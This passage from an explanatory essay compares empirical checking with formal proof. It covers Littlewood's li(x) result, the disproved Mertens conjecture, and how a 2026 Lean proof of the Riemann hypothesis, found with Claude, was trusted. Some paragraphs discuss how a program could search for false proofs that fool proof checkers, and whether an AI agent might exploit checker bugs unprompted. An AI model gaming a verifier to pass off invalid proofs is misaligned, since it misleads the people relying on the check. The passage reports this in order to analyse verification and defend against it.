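| Mertens conjecture | Every x up to 10¹⁶ | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | More than ten trillion zeros | Proved in November 2026 |

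The smooth function li(x) estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and li(x) gives about 78,628. The estimate is too high at every value in the range checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Later calculations suggest that this first happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

The reason is that two effects compete. The formula has a steady upward bias, and irregularities in the primes push the difference both ways. Littlewood showed that, relative to the bias, these irregularities can keep growing in proportion to log log log x. This is 1.3 when x is 10¹⁹ and only 1.9 when x is 10³¹⁶, so almost none of the growth occurs in the range where a computer can check every number. The 3/n rule does not apply because the checked cases were the smallest numbers, not a random sample, and moving to larger numbers was in effect a distribution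 shift.

The Mertens conjecture uses the scores from ARC's number-theory example, +1 for an even number of prime factors and −1 for an odd number, except that a number divisible by the square of a prime scores 0. The conjecture is that |M(x)|, the absolute value of the total score up to x, is less than √x for every x above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 by showing that M(x)/√x sometimes exceeds 1.06, although they did not find a specific x where this happens.

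The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the trivial ones, lie on one line. It is equivalent to a claim slightly weaker than the Mertens conjecture: for any exponent above ½, |M(x)| eventually stays below x raised to that exponent. All the computed totals were consistent with both claims, but the Mertens conjecture was disproved in 1985. Many number theorists had doubted it well before then because they had a theoretical understanding of why the totals should behave as they do, which a longer table of values could not have given them.

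### A proof that nobody had read

Belief in the Riemann hypothesis no longer depends on checking zeros of the zeta function, but people's reasons for believing the proof are also partly empirical. The first version, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as admitting that the complete argument came before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

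Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of work, twelve referees said they were "99% sure" that it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then turned to formal proof, and his team spent about 20 work-years on a formal version, which they finished in 2014.

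In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, but this check does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its new theorems. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

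Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any such proof. The table shows how the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them within a day.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
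| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the two and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

The first answer is stronger than usual because the statement came before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how it was added to the library.

The last question matters because checkers have had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to inspect one expression. A separate checker, nanoda, did inspect it, but a week-old copy had an unrelated bug that let it through. Two checkers rarely share a fault by accident, but a program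 can search for a false proof that both accept, much as the Go adversary searched for positions that KataGo misjudged. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs without being told to.

Another fault let Lean "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, traced it to compiled code that returned a whole piece of text where Lean's logic required an empty one. The bug affected Lean 4.33.1, the version in which the Riemann proof was first checked. But exploiting the bug adds an assumption to a proof's list of axioms, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only the three standard axioms in the Riemann proof's list.

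Lean's developers responded to the kernel bugs with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) notes that the proof assumes set theory is consistent, that the official Lean kernel checked the proof, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could have bugs. A second version in another programming language, con-ron, makes it less likely that a compiler bug would go unnoticed.

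The evidence is somewhat circular, because Claude found the Riemann proof and wrote one of its checkers, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run the tests. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof checker as a conventional program that follows fixed rules, unlike the statistical model that wrote the proof. More importantly, other people wrote nanoda and several of the other checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the tests.

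### How far proof differs from a track record

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read its proof, simplified it and used its ideas elsewhere without running into trouble, not merely because a proof exists. The three concluded that proofs about computer programs could not earn the same trust, because they were so long and dull that nobody would read them.

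The first Riemann proof was such a text, and mathematicians trusted it within a day. Instead of scrutinizing the proof itself, experts had examined the formal statement, programmers had attacked and repaired the checkers, and dozens of people had repeated the computation. This was enough to establish that the theorem is true, but it didn't give mathematicians the understanding they get from reading a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect that understanding to come from later work.

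James Fetzer objected in 1988, much as Littlewood and Strigini did later, that a proof concerns an abstract algorithm and not the physical machine that runs it. The theorem about Con-leche, for example, concerns its checking method, while people's confidence that a particular computer carried out that method depends on experience with processors, memory and compilers. A mathematician's confidence in checking a proof on paper similarly depends on memory and attention.

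So trust in a long proof includes trust in the checker's track record, but that record supports a different kind of conclusion from an optimiser's. Experience with a checker supports the belief that it accepts only valid proofs. If it does, a proof it accepts about all numbers holds even for those near 10³¹⁶, which no computer will ever test one by one. The checker needs no experience with numbers that large, because each step of the proof is a short, finite manipulation of symbols, of a kind it has handled billions of times. An optimiser's successful runs support only the belief that it will do well on similar problems, and it is uncertain whether an unfamiliar problem is similar.
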